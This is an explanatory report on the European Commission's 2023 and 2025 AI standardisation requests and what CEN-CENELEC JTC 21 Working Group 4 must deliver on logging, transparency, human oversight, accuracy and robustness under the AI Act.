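# What CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 Working Group 4 has to deliver under the EU's AI standardisation request (M/593)

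## The Commission's request of May 2023

On 22 May 2023, the European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union, asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for technical standards on ten subjects in artificial intelligence. Catalogues of standards list this request as M/593, as in iTeh's entry *M/593*. The standards were to support the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, which was then still a proposal. The Act sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants or grade exams. For example, a human must be able to oversee the system, and its accuracy must be appropriate. The lawmakers largely left it to standards to specify how a developer can meet these requirements and how an inspector can tell whether they have been met.

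CEN and CENELEC draft the standards in JTC 21, their joint committee on AI. Its Working Group 4, "Foundational and societal aspects", handles logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The group's task originates in the 2023 request, which the Commission replaced in June 2025.

### The standards bodies and the rules for a request

CEN is the European Committee for Standardisation, and CENELEC is the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardisation. Their members are national standards bodies and national electrotechnical committees. Experts, including those who work for companies, have to apply through the standards body of their country, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards. CEN and CENELEC formed a focus group on AI in December 2018, according to the Commission's Interoperable Europe site. They set up JTC 21 in June 2021, two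 months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. By September 2025 organisations from more than 20 countries were taking part in JTC 21, including businesses, researchers, consumers and NGOs, according to the Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides from the committee. Commission officials attend JTC 21's meetings as "European Counsellors" but do not draft the standards.

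The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), the law behind this system, defines a standard as a technical specification that a recognised body has adopted for repeated use and that nobody has to follow. A European standard is one adopted by CEN, CENELEC or the third recognised organisation, the telecommunications institute ETSI. Other technical specifications from the three organisations are called European standardisation deliverables. A European standard is a harmonised standard only if the organisation adopted it at the Commission's request and for the application of EU harmonisation legislation, meaning laws that set common rules across the single market. What the 2023 request could achieve depended on this difference between European and harmonised standards.

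When the Commission requests standards, it sets out what the documents must contain and when they are due. It consults the standards organisations and the EU-funded groups that represent small firms, consumers and other interests, and it submits the text to a committee of member-state representatives. Each organisation then has one month to say whether it accepts. Since a 2022 amendment, only delegates of the national standards bodies may take that decision, approve the new work items or adopt the finished standard. The organisations keep the Commission informed while they draft, and both sides check the finished documents against the request. If a harmonised standard satisfies the legal requirements it is meant to cover, the Commission must publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) reports that in October 2026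 the Commission proposed a new regulation that would repeal these rules. Both AI requests, however, are based on the 2012 rules.

A harmonised standard gains its legal force when the Commission publishes its reference. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, *Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*, authorities must then presume that a high-risk system that conforms to the standard meets the law's requirements, to the extent that the standard covers them. For example, if CEN and CENELEC adopt a standard on logging and the Commission cites it, a provider (the company that develops the system and puts it on the market) that follows the standard does not have to show separately that its logs satisfy the Act's article on record-keeping. An authority that disagrees has to prove that they do not. The presumption does not extend to human oversight unless the standard covers that article too,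 so each harmonised standard has an annex that matches its clauses to the articles of the law.

A provider may show compliance without following the standard, but it then bears the extra work and risk. If a member state or the European Parliament objects that a standard falls short of the law, the Commission can restrict or withdraw the reference to it.

### Ten subjects

The Commission adopted the request as an implementing decision in English, French and German, all three authentic. The German version of its annexes, the European Commission's *Anhänge des Durchführungsbeschlusses der Kommission über einen Normungsauftrag* (2023), lists standards or deliverables on:

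1. risk management systems for AI systems
2. governance and quality of the datasets used to develop AI systems
3. record-keeping through logging
4. transparency and information for users
5. human oversight
6. accuracy
7. robustness
8. cybersecurity
9. quality management systems for providers, including the monitoring of systems already on the market
10. conformity assessment, meaning the procedures for checking a system, and its provider's quality management, against the requirements

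Annex I listed the ten subjects, and Annex II set out what the documents had to contain, beginning with conditions common to all ten. The standards had to reflect the generally acknowledged state of the art, which the Commission took to mean established good practice and not necessarily the newest research. They had to use the same terminology throughout and, where necessary, include test procedures and criteria that an outsider can verify objectively, which is hard to do for a subject like transparency. CEN and CENELEC were to write mainly "horizontal" specifications, which apply to high-risk systems of every kind, but could add "vertical" ones for a particular sector or use. Since no standard can cover every use, the Commission wanted at least a range of technical options for manufacturers to choose from.

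An earlier English version, the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* (2022), went out for comment on 5 December 2022. It has the same ten subjects, and the final request kept much of its Annex II. Several of the changes, however, are in items 2 to 7, which cover datasets and the five subjects of Working Group 4.

For datasets (item 2), the Commission asked for specifications on how providers generate, collect and prepare data, and on whether the data are representative, relevant, complete and correct. The draft had already mentioned biases, and the adopted English text, as quoted by Davis and Schmidt (2025) in *Standardised bias?*, calls for "procedures for detecting and addressing biases and potential for proxy discrimination". Proxy discrimination occurs when a system does not use a protected trait but relies on a substitute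 for it, as years of part-time work may be for sex. Davis and Schmidt doubt that a standards committee can settle such matters. They argue that even technical specialists dispute what bias is, and that a standard may turn out too vague to guide anyone or too rigid for the variety of systems it has to fit. Within JTC 21, this item went to Working Group 3.

The request covers logging (item 3) in one short paragraph. A system must record events automatically so that people can trace what it did at any point in its life and monitor it in operation. The records must also help the provider monitor the system after sale. The Commission left the drafters to decide which events to record, how long to keep the records and what format to use.

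On transparency (item 4), the Commission asked for standards that give providers design solutions to make a system's operation clear enough for users to understand its output, and rules for the accompanying instructions, covering capabilities, limitations and maintenance. "User" here means whoever puts the system to work, which the final law calls the deployer. The instructions must separate what different groups need to know, such as a hospital physicist and a ward nurse. The draft referred to professional profiles and "lay users", and the German text to professional and other users. In the draft, the information had to be sufficient for users to interpret the output and use it "appropriately"; in the adopted text, it has to enable them to use the output in a way that reduces risks, which gives an assessor something more definite to look for.

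Item 5 covers human oversight. The provider must build some measures into the system before sale where technically feasible, such as a stop button, and identify others for the user to carry out, such as having a trained person review certain results. Together, these measures must enable users to understand, monitor, interpret, assess and influence the relevant aspects of the system's operation. The Commission added a rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces. The draft required oversight measures to "foresee the possibility" that users would not act on a match unless two people had separately verified it. The adopted German text is firmer in requiring measures to ensure that users do not act before at least two people have checked and confirmed the match. However, it bans only action based on the match alone and omits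 the word "separately".

Accuracy (item 6) needed a definition because its everyday statistical sense can mislead. If ten patients in a thousand have cancer, a program that declares all thousand healthy is right 99 per cent of the time but misses every case. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) had raised a problem of this kind with the AI Act proposal in early 2022. *ICCL recommendations in European Commission's AI standardisation request* (Shrishak, 2023) quotes the adopted request, which defines accuracy as "the capability of the AI system to perform the task" for which it was designed and treats statistical accuracy as only "one of several possible metrics". The Commission moved this definition into the body of the text from a footnote in the draft. Shrishak welcomed the clarification but still found the term misleading. The standards must ensure an "appropriate" level of accuracy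 and let providers declare their metrics and levels, but the Commission set no figure and wanted metrics for particular kinds of system only where justified.

Robustness (item 7) has the shortest entry. The standards must take account of relevant sources of errors, faults and inconsistencies, and of the system's interaction with its surroundings. The draft also included systems that continue to learn after sale, "notably in respect to feedback loops". In a feedback loop, a system's output returns to it as input, so early mistakes can reinforce themselves. This can happen when a hospital triage system retrains on records that its own advice has shaped. The adopted German text has no such clause under robustness. It lists systems that continue to learn among the general conditions, as a risk that must receive attention in all ten subjects, and does not mention feedback loops. *Igniting the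 Path to Trustworthy AI*, the law firm CMS's summary of the request, still listed learning systems under robustness.

### A request ahead of its law

The Commission issued the request more than a year before the AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It wanted standards to be ready when the law began to apply, which it first expected around the turn of 2025, according to *ETUC's position on the draft standardization request*, a CEN-CENELEC article on the European Trade Union Confederation's comments. The Commission had sent out a first draft on 20 May 2022. The requirements in Annex II therefore rest on the Commission's April 2021 proposal for the Act, which Parliament and the member states were still negotiating.

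In May 2023 the Commission could ask only for "European standards" or other deliverables, which carry no presumption of conformity. A harmonised standard serves the application of an EU law, and there was no AI law yet. Shrishak was describing a later stage when he wrote in June 2023 that companies that met the standards would count as having fulfilled the AI Act. Parliament and the member states first had to pass the law. The Commission then had to make a new request for harmonised standards and cite the results.

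The Commission expected this, though it said so less directly in the final request than in the draft. In the draft, it said it might amend the request once the Act had passed, in order to ask for harmonised standards. The final decision, the European Commission's *Durchführungsbeschluss der Kommission vom 22.5.2023 über einen Normungsauftrag* (2023), has no such sentence. Its recitals note that the law is under negotiation, that further standardisation work will follow, and that the scope or deadlines may need adjusting. Annex II adds that the same subjects may come up again in a future request for harmonised standards. CEN and CENELEC accepted the request on these terms in June 2023, according to the timeline the Commission presented in February 2024.

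The draft required CEN and CENELEC to report to the Commission any "undue interference" that threatened its policy objectives, the public interest or the rights of persons with disabilities. The final decision also drops this duty, though it keeps the principle that the public interest should take "a prominent role". Shrishak thought it unclear how the Commission would check that this principle was followed, since some participants in standards bodies have business models that may not serve the public interest.

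The draft gave CEN and CENELEC until 31 January 2025 to adopt all ten sets of documents. The adopted decision moved the deadline to 30 April 2025 and the expiry of the request from 30 November 2025 to 28 February 2026. That left just over 23 months from the day of adoption. The first four were for preparing a work programme, which CMS calculated was due on 22 September 2023. CMS called the deadline difficult because most standards take three to four years. It looks even tighter against the Commission's own figures of October 2026. The Commission wants to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

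CMS saw taking over as much as possible from ISO, the international standards organisation, as one way to save time. The decision allowed this, provided that the results were fully in line with European values. In practice, the condition ruled out some obvious candidates, including ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The Commission found that this standard's goals and definitions did not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires, and it asked for a new standard for item 9. By September 2024, CEN and CENELEC were reporting "significant delays", according to the recitals of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). JTC 21 did not expect its first mature drafts to be ready for public comment until the last quarter of 2025, some six months after the deadline for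 finished standards.

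## How the ten items were shared among the working groups

JTC 21 has more than 300 experts, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, the committee's page on the CEN-CENELEC website. They work in five groups, four of which draft the requested standards.

Working Group 1, the Strategic Advisory Group, deals with matters that concern the whole committee. Its members have discussed the key definitions that all the AI standards should share and are writing a guide to how the standards fit together. WG 2, "Operational aspects", has risk management and quality management. The entry for *AI Conformity assessment framework* in the project catalogue of DIN, the German standards institute, confirms that WG 2 also has conformity assessment. The framework will cover checks by the provider itself and checks involving an outside "notified body". WG 3, "Engineering aspects", drafts the standards on datasets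 and bias and works on a logging standard with the international organisations ISO and IEC. WG 4 has items 3 to 7, and WG 5 has cybersecurity.

The table gives the position in early 2026, when WG 4's main document had two parts (the group later divided it further).

| Item of the request | Group | Main standard | More specific standards from WG 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk management | WG 2 | prEN 18228 | |
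| 2. Datasets | WG 3 | prEN 18284 (datasets), prEN 18283 (bias) | |
| 3. Logging | WG 4 | prEN 18229-1 | ISO/IEC 24970 |
| 4. Transparency | WG 4 | prEN 18229-1 | |
| 5. Human oversight | WG 4 | prEN 18229-1 | |
| 6. Accuracy | WG 4 | prEN 18229-2 | ISO/IEC 23282 (language), prEN 18281 (computer vision) |
| 7. Robustness | WG 4 | prEN 18229-2 | ISO/IEC 24029 series (neural networks) |
| 8. Cybersecurity | WG 5 | prEN 18282 | |
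| 9. Quality management | WG 2 | prEN 18286 | |
| 10. Conformity assessment | WG 2 | prEN 18285 | |

Of the main standards in the table, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from July, lists only the one on quality management as published, under the number EN 18286:2026. Its draft had failed to win enough votes at the public enquiry, which closed in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments.

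### One framework for five items

WG 4 began a single "AI trustworthiness framework", work item JT021008, rather than a separate standard for each of its five items. According to the British Standards Institution's notice of the proposal, *Activation of PWI AI trustworthiness framework*, the framework would contain terminology, "high-level horizontal requirements", and a method for adapting those requirements to a particular sector or use. For detail it would refer to other standards from ISO/IEC, CEN-CENELEC, ETSI or the engineers' association IEEE. A profile for hospital software, for instance, might combine the general requirement that a person can oversee the system with the medical standards relevant to that person's training.

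The aim was to make the requirements consistent with one another, which matters in practice because the five subjects overlap. A person overseeing a system has to understand its output, which is a matter of transparency, and an investigator needs the logs to find out whether that person stepped in. Five separate drafting teams could easily have defined the overseer differently.

The framework also absorbed work that might have become separate standards. JTC 21's internal dashboard of 31 August 2024, which the European Trade Union Confederation reprinted in its *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), has an entry for a standard on setting accuracy thresholds. WG 4 had concluded that the framework would cover the subject, and planned to refer to an existing ISO/IEC specification, TS 4213, for measuring the accuracy of systems that sort cases into categories.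 According to the dashboard, WG 4 still had to agree the scope and depth of the accuracy work with the Commission and its Joint Research Centre. Depth was difficult to settle because general requirements are quicker to draft and suit many systems, but an inspector needs something definite to check.

JTC 21 prefers to build on international work where it can, partly to keep European standards close to those used elsewhere. It is developing the logging standard jointly with SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI, with both committees working on the same text in parallel. In 2024, however, JTC 21 declined to develop the framework this way, and it made the same decision on risk management. ETUC reported that the reason was "the specificities of the European context". BSI's notice gives some idea of what these were. The drafters meant to align the framework with the AI Act's requirements for high-risk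 systems and with European values, including fundamental rights, whereas an international standard also has to serve countries that have no such law.

One of WG 4's smaller projects was a draft standard on AI-enhanced nudging, the use of AI to steer people's choices. When JTC 21 agreed to develop it jointly with ISO/IEC, the project needed a new proposal with the European references removed. Removing them may be acceptable for a voluntary standard on nudging, but it would have defeated the purpose of a document meant to show compliance with a European law.

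### The working draft and its division

According to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, work on the framework began on 20 March 2024, ten months after the Commission's request. On 12 November, less than six months before the deadline for finished standards, WG 4 circulated a working draft (N 830) to the experts of the national standards bodies, who had until 10 December to comment.

The draft contained high-level horizontal requirements and was to serve as "an entry point to related standards", according to a contributor's post, *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024), on the site of StandICT, an EU-funded programme that supports European experts in standards work. The draft referred to WG 2's drafts for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, to WG 3 for details of logging, accuracy, datasets and bias, and to WG 5 for cybersecurity. ETUC's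 newsletter of December 2024 reports that the draft also took up extensive comments from the consumer organisation ANEC, which wanted the framework to follow an AI system through its life as a product or service on the market.

In November 2024, most of the standards that the framework refers to did not yet exist. ISO and IEC had published three of the four parts of their series on data quality, but the standards on bias, datasets, logging and cybersecurity were still being drafted. As late as September, JTC 21 was voting on whether to start the one on computer vision. A provider could have read the general requirement in the framework, followed the reference and found nothing usable.

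Accuracy and robustness gave WG 4 particular difficulty. In StandICT's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21*, one of the framework's contributors appealed "urgently" for experts on both subjects and invited them to join either WG 4 or WG 3. More experts would have solved only part of the problem, because there was little settled knowledge about robustness to write down. JTC 21 had already adopted an ISO/IEC report on the robustness of neural networks, and according to the dashboard not much more content was available, "since this is the frontier of research at the moment". *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026), co-written by the framework's project editor, Piercosma Bisconti, lists stochastic behaviour and dependence on data among the features that make AI hard to standardise. A stochastic system can give different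 outputs for the same input, so passing a single test proves less than it would for a brake or a boiler.

In 2025 WG 4 divided the framework into Part 1, on logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2, on accuracy and robustness. A likely reason is that the first three subjects were further advanced, and the timetable fits this. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), the Serbian standards institute's catalogue entry for Part 1, dates the draft's comment stage to 12 November 2024 and the next stage to 13 August 2025. WG 4 reviewed the last objections to Part 1 on 7 and 9 January 2026 and those to Part 2 on 28 and 30 January, according to ETUC's February 2026 newsletter. After each review, the group's version was to go to the Commission before the public enquiry.

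The framework's scope narrowed over time. In the Serbian entry, Part 1 still has the original scope, including the method for adapting requirements to sectors. By February 2026 the descriptions of both parts listed terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance on the named subjects, but no longer mentioned the method or called the requirements "high-level". This looks like a shift from a general guide to other standards towards a standard that a provider could follow directly.

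### Datasets and bias belong to Working Group 3

WG 3 is responsible for the standards on datasets and bias, and WG 4 has no formal part in either. JTC 21's dashboard of August 2024, DIN's catalogue and ETUC's report of February 2026 all place both projects in WG 3, and the dashboard lists Michael van Hartskamp as editor of both. WG 3 was working on these subjects before the two drafts. DIN's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* dates the group's project on an international report about bias to July 2023, and WG 3 also wrote JTC 21's first report on data governance, which DIN expressly links to item 2 of the request. According to *Standardised bias?*, however, JTC 21's earlier publications on data governance and the treatment of unwanted bias are technical recommendations or specifications, not standards.

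The two groups came closest to sharing a project with a proposed guideline on improving accuracy, which the dashboard lists under both. WG 4 postponed the guideline after deciding that it was not needed for the request.

prEN 18284, the dataset standard, covers how a provider designs, collects and prepares its data. It applies to the training data from which a system learns, the validation data that developers use to adjust it, and the test data on which they measure the result. According to DIN, it defines metrics and methods for judging the qualities of data that item 2 of the request names, such as representativeness.

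prEN 18283 covers bias in the finished system as well as in the data, including bias that results from how developers design an algorithm. It contains concepts, measures and requirements for assessing bias and treating it. Its scope is limited to bias that the provider and deployer do not want, judged by their own specification of the system and in the context of the AI Act. Some such limit is necessary, since every selection system is meant to favour somebody: a system that picks lorry drivers should prefer people with a licence. But the limit makes a good deal depend on the specification. If an employer asks for applicants who resemble its best past employees, and nearly all of those were men, the unwanted preference is already in the specification. The reference to the AI Act should stop a provider from simply calling such a preference intended, though drafters still have to turn that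 into a test.

CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* confirms that the Commission formally requested the bias standard to support the Act's data governance requirements. In August 2024, JTC 21 had been less certain which items of the request the standard covered. The dashboard showed a tick against one item and question marks against two more. WG 3 circulated a working draft in March 2026, and ETUC proposed adding guidance on how to reduce bias. DIN's catalogue lists the English draft with the date November 2026.

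### A recruitment system under several standards

The division of work between the two groups is clear in principle but harder to apply to an actual product. Suppose a company uses ten years of hiring records from engineering firms to train a system that ranks job applicants. Women are 5 per cent of the people in the records but 20 per cent of the applicants the system will rank.

The dataset standard covers the gap between the records and the applicants. Under it, the provider would assess whether its data represent the people on whom an employer will use the system. This supports Article 10 of the AI Act, on data governance. If the provider then tests the system and finds that it overlooks 20 per cent of the qualified men and 40 per cent of the qualified women, the bias standard covers measuring and treating that difference. Better data may reduce the difference but may not remove it. Complete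 and correct records could still reflect managers who preferred men, and a design choice such as giving points for unbroken employment could put women at a disadvantage whatever the records contained.

WG 4 takes over from here. Article 13 covers the instructions the employer needs, which must explain the system's limitations, including its weaker results for women. Article 14 requires that a recruiter be able to understand the ranking and depart from it. Adam Leon Smith, in *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, lists these articles among the subjects on which the AI Act standards must be consistent. He edits the quality management standard, which has to fit with all of them.

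The two groups' subjects overlap most awkwardly on accuracy. If women are also 20 per cent of the qualified applicants, the system overlooks 24 per cent of all qualified people. WG 4's part on accuracy has to settle how to measure and declare that figure, which is the weighted average of the two rates that WG 3's standard would have the provider compare. A provider could correctly declare the 24 per cent without telling the employer that the system misses qualified women at twice the rate of qualified men. To prevent this, either the accuracy standard has to require results by group or the transparency standard has to require that the bias measurements be included in the instructions.

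The human check also depends on WG 3's work. A recruiter who looks only at the top twenty names never sees the women whom the system ranked too low. Even a recruiter who reads every application sees them one at a time, and a difference between two rates does not show in a single application, so somebody has to measure the bias first and tell the recruiter what to watch for. By September 2024, Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, had sent JTC 21 documents on human oversight that addressed both WG 4's framework and WG 2's risk management standard. The risk management standard also matters here because it covers risks to fundamental rights and whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

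### Working Group 4's other documents

WG 4 also writes documents that the Commission did not request. JTC 21's dashboard listed several of them under a heading that described work beyond the request as "currently lower priority". At the committee's plenary in Turin in November 2024, WG 1 reported that the work programme should concentrate on the requested standards from then on, and the Commission urged JTC 21 to speed them up.

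EN 18274 sets out what a professional AI ethicist should be able to do. It sorts the competences into knowledge, skills and attitudes, and connects them to the tasks of the job. They include an understanding of European values and fundamental rights. An employer could use the standard to write a job description, but it is irrelevant to whether a particular AI system meets the requirements for high-risk systems.

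TR 18145 is a 31-page technical report on environmentally sustainable AI. According to iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21/WG 4*, it provides a framework for quantifying AI's environmental impact over its whole life cycle. The calculation includes emissions from electricity use and emissions that AI may help avoid, for example by managing energy demand. WG 4 has also had a project on metrics for environmental impact, and early-stage projects on training organisations in AI ethics, tools for handling ethical issues, and assessing AI's impact on fundamental rights.

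The transparency taxonomy, ISO/IEC 12792, is closer to the request. ISO/IEC led its development and JTC 21 took part, with WG 4 as the responsible European group. It classifies the kinds of information that different people may need about an AI system and explains what each is for. JTC 21 marked it on the dashboard as supporting the request, but warned that a couple of the documents marked this way would not become harmonised standards. A provider might well use the taxonomy to organise its instructions for an employer, but the requirements meant to answer item 4 are in the framework.

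By July 2026 the ethicist standard, the environmental report and the taxonomy had been published, while every part of the framework was still a draft. WG 4 does not have to satisfy the Commission that documents outside the request cover the articles of a law, which may help explain why it finished its lower-priority work first.

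## The new request of June 2025

On 23 June 2025 the Commission adopted a new request to CEN and CENELEC, decision C(2025) 3871. Article 4 of the decision repeals the 2023 request, so the 2025 text alone now defines what WG 4 has to deliver. Although the new request is legally a replacement, catalogues list it as M/613 and treat it as an amendment. iTeh's *M/613* entry is titled "Artificial Intelligence_Amd 1 to M/593", and CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) also describes it as an amendment.

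The confusion probably goes back to January 2025. On 14 January, the European Commission sent out its *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025) for comment, with a deadline of 11 February. The draft would have kept the old decision in force and changed parts of it. A notice on the draft states that the Commission had neither adopted nor endorsed the text. Adam Leon Smith, the editor of the quality management standard, gives 14 January as the date of the amendment, but no amendment took effect that month.

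By June the Commission had decided that the changes were so extensive that a new decision would be clearer. The signed version contains a citation error. If CEN or CENELEC had refused the request, Article 5 would have kept in force decision C(2019) 4281 "in its version of 22 May 2023", but the AI request of that date is C(2023)3215. The error did no harm because both bodies carried on with the work.

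The European Commission gives two reasons for the revision. First, the AI Act had become law, so the Commission could now ask for harmonised standards, and the technical requirements had to match the final text. Second, CEN and CENELEC had reported in September 2024 that the work was significantly delayed, so it needed new dates. The change in the law would have been enough to prompt a revision, since the Commission had already announced one in its standardisation programme of February 2024, seven months before it received the report on the delays.

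### Working Group 4's five items

The ten subjects stay the same. What changed for WG 4 is Annex II, which sets out what the standards must contain.

| Item | 2023 request | 2025 request |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Logging | purpose of the records | all elements of Article 12 |
| 4. Transparency | design solutions, content of the instructions | all elements of Article 13 |
| 5. Human oversight | built-in measures, measures for users, a rule on biometric identification | all elements of Article 14 |
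| 6. Accuracy | definition, appropriate level, declared metrics | a fuller text of its own, supporting Article 15(3) |
| 7. Robustness | errors, faults, interaction with surroundings | all elements of Article 15(4) |

The new entries are mostly shorter than the old ones but require more of WG 4, which now has to work through each article sentence by sentence. Anything it leaves out is a gap in the delivery. The 2023 robustness entry, for example, did not mention feedback loops. Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that continue to learn after sale to reduce the risk that biased outputs return as inputs, so the subject is back in the robustness standard.

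However, the drafters get less help, because an instruction to cover all of the Act's general wording does not specify how much detail is enough. The Commission asks for an "appropriate level", which leaves much open to dispute. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards, and the Commission later listed the level of detail in the technical requirements among the main problems they found.

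The short formula would have suited accuracy poorly, because Article 15(3) requires only that the instructions state the system's accuracy levels and the metrics behind them. A standard could cover every element of that paragraph and still require little more than filling in a form, which may be why the Commission kept a separate text for accuracy. That text retains the broad definition of accuracy and again sets no figure. The 2023 request let providers declare their metrics, but the new standards must require providers to select metrics, measure them reliably and validate their effectiveness, taking into account the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

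This could matter for the recruitment system that misses qualified women twice as often as qualified men. A provider that declared only the overall figure would struggle to show that its metric was effective, given the risk of discrimination. However, the Commission does not expressly require results by group.

### The check by two people

Both the 2022 draft and the 2023 request included a rule that users of remote biometric identification should not act on a match until two people had checked it. The 2025 entry on human oversight omits this rule, but WG 4 must still cover it because the standard must cover all elements of Article 14 of the final Act, and Article 14(5) contains the rule.

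Suppose a football club, in a country whose law permits it, uses cameras to compare faces at the gates with photographs of banned supporters. If the system reports a match, Article 14(5) bars the club from turning the person away on that basis until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The word "separately", which the German text of 2023 lacked, affects the design, because a second reviewer who can see that a colleague has confirmed the match may agree without checking. A provider could therefore hide each reviewer's answer from the other and send the alert to the gate only after both have confirmed.

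The same check also involves logging and transparency. Article 12 requires the logs of such a system to identify the people who verified the result, and Article 13 requires the instructions to describe the oversight measures. The Commission wants the standards to reflect such connections explicitly, as far as possible.

The Act exempts police, migration, border and asylum uses from the check by two people where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The drafters therefore have to allow for a system that one officer may use alone in one country but not in another. They also have little control over the reviewers' competence, because the Commission's checklist for harmonised standards calls for requirements on a product's design and properties, not on a company's competence or resources. A standard can require two separate logins and instructions that specify the training reviewers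 need, but the organisation using the system has to provide that training.

Elsewhere in Annex II, the Commission still refers the drafters to section 2.5 for sector-specific rules on human oversight, but that section contains none. The reference is probably left over from when the section included the biometric rule. This has little effect on WG 4, because the general conditions allow it to write provisions for biometric systems or particular sectors.

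### Conditions for every standard

Each harmonised standard has an Annex Z (Annex ZA in the drafts) that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements. The annex must also list any relevant requirements that the standard covers only in part or not at all. If WG 4 left out the check by two people, for instance, it would have to list the omission there, and the provider of the stadium system would have to show compliance with Article 14(5) another way. The drafters must also distinguish the clauses that are necessary for compliance from those that are only advice.

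A standard may not contradict the Act's definitions. If it defines a term differently without contradicting the Act, it must point out the difference in its foreword and Annex Z, and the Act's definition prevails. The Commission ruled out ISO/IEC 42001 partly because ISO's management standards define "risk" differently from the Act. The Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, while those standards define it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, normally the organisation's own. Under their definition, a company could thus treat a lawsuit from a rejected applicant as a risk but not the unfair rejection itself.

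Under the new request, any ISO or IEC text that CEN and CENELEC adopt must be consistent with the AI Act's definitions, objectives and obligations. It must also respect the EU's values, as the 2023 request already required. This makes it risky for WG 4 to adopt an international text unchanged, even if the text is technically sound.

The rule on references affects WG 4 most directly. The Commission wants drafters to avoid chains of references, in which one standard refers to a second, which refers to a third. Where chains remain, every link must be clear and specific. Drafters may not claim that a clause covers a legal requirement if the clause merely refers to another standard that addresses it. If WG 4 wrote only that a provider must log events according to ISO/IEC 24970, it could not claim that its standard covers Article 12.

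That was awkward for a framework meant as an entry point to other standards. The rule was already in the January draft of the request, which came two months after WG 4 circulated its working draft. The officials who reviewed the drafts in February also found problems with how the standards fitted together. Their objections may help explain why WG 4 later narrowed the framework's scope.

### Ten weeks to deliver

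The decision gave CEN and CENELEC until 31 August 2025 to deliver all the standards, just under ten weeks after the Commission signed it. They had two months from notification to update their work programme, so they could submit it about a week before the standards were due. The first of the new three-monthly progress reports would have been due after the deadline.

The deadline had seemed a little less strange in January, when the draft would have left seven and a half months to meet it. The Commission did not adopt the decision until June, but kept the same deadline. By then it knew that the standards would be late. Kroet (2025) had reported in April, in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*, that CEN and CENELEC expected to complete the work in 2026.

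Slides on JTC 21 that the Council of the EU circulated in September 2025 give the new deadline as August 2026. The signed decision sets 31 August 2025 as the deadline for both the standards and the final report, and the January draft has the same date, so August 2026 was probably a working target. At the time, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026.

The Commission does not appear to have extended the request since. In February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delay, but it mentioned only the 2023 and 2025 versions of the request. It was not planning to write "common specifications", the technical rules that Article 41 of the Act lets it use to fill a gap in the standards, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It might also issue guidance.

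The request remains in force despite the missed deadline and expires on 28 February 2027, which is now the more important date for WG 4. A harmonised standard must be based on a Commission request, so the status of one adopted in March 2027 would be uncertain unless the Commission had extended or renewed the request. A law of July 2026, described in Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, gives companies more time to meet the high-risk obligations, but that postponement does not extend the request.

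### Who takes part, and who may know

The AI Act calls for balanced representation of interests in standards work. In the 2025 request, the Commission applied this by requiring CEN and CENELEC to report how they have facilitated "appropriate representation and effective participation", including for small firms and societal groups. The Commission set no quotas and did not require them to publish who takes part.

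Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, thought this was not enough. On 16 July 2025, about three weeks after the Commission adopted the request, it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It objected that the public could not find out who sat on JTC 21 or whose interests they represented, that the minutes were not public, and that big technology companies dominated the work. It wanted the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups, and it wanted consultants to disclose their clients.

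The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September. Her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, quotes an earlier reply in which the Commission told the organisation it could not share minutes with the general public "for both personal data protection and copyright reasons". The Commission had also denied responsibility for what the standards bodies produce and how they produce it. Anjinho found this difficult to reconcile with the case law. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission must subject the bodies' work to "detailed monitoring". In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

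In its reply of 12 February 2026, the European Commission accepted the duty to monitor but argued that the 2024 judgment covers only standards cited in the Official Journal, not drafts, agendas or minutes, which have no legal effects. It added that disclosing these documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell the finished standards. The argument about legal effects is plausible for a draft that may still change, but less convincing for the minutes of a standard that the Commission has already cited, because they may help to explain a text that forms part of EU law.

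The Commission had no official figures on participation. It cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's inclusiveness group had launched in March 2025, according to which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This does not answer the complaint, because the "independents" may include the consultants whose clients the organisation wanted to know about. The Commission could not easily check, because the JTC 21 folders its officials can open on the standards bodies' online platform show only which national body appointed each expert, not who employs them.

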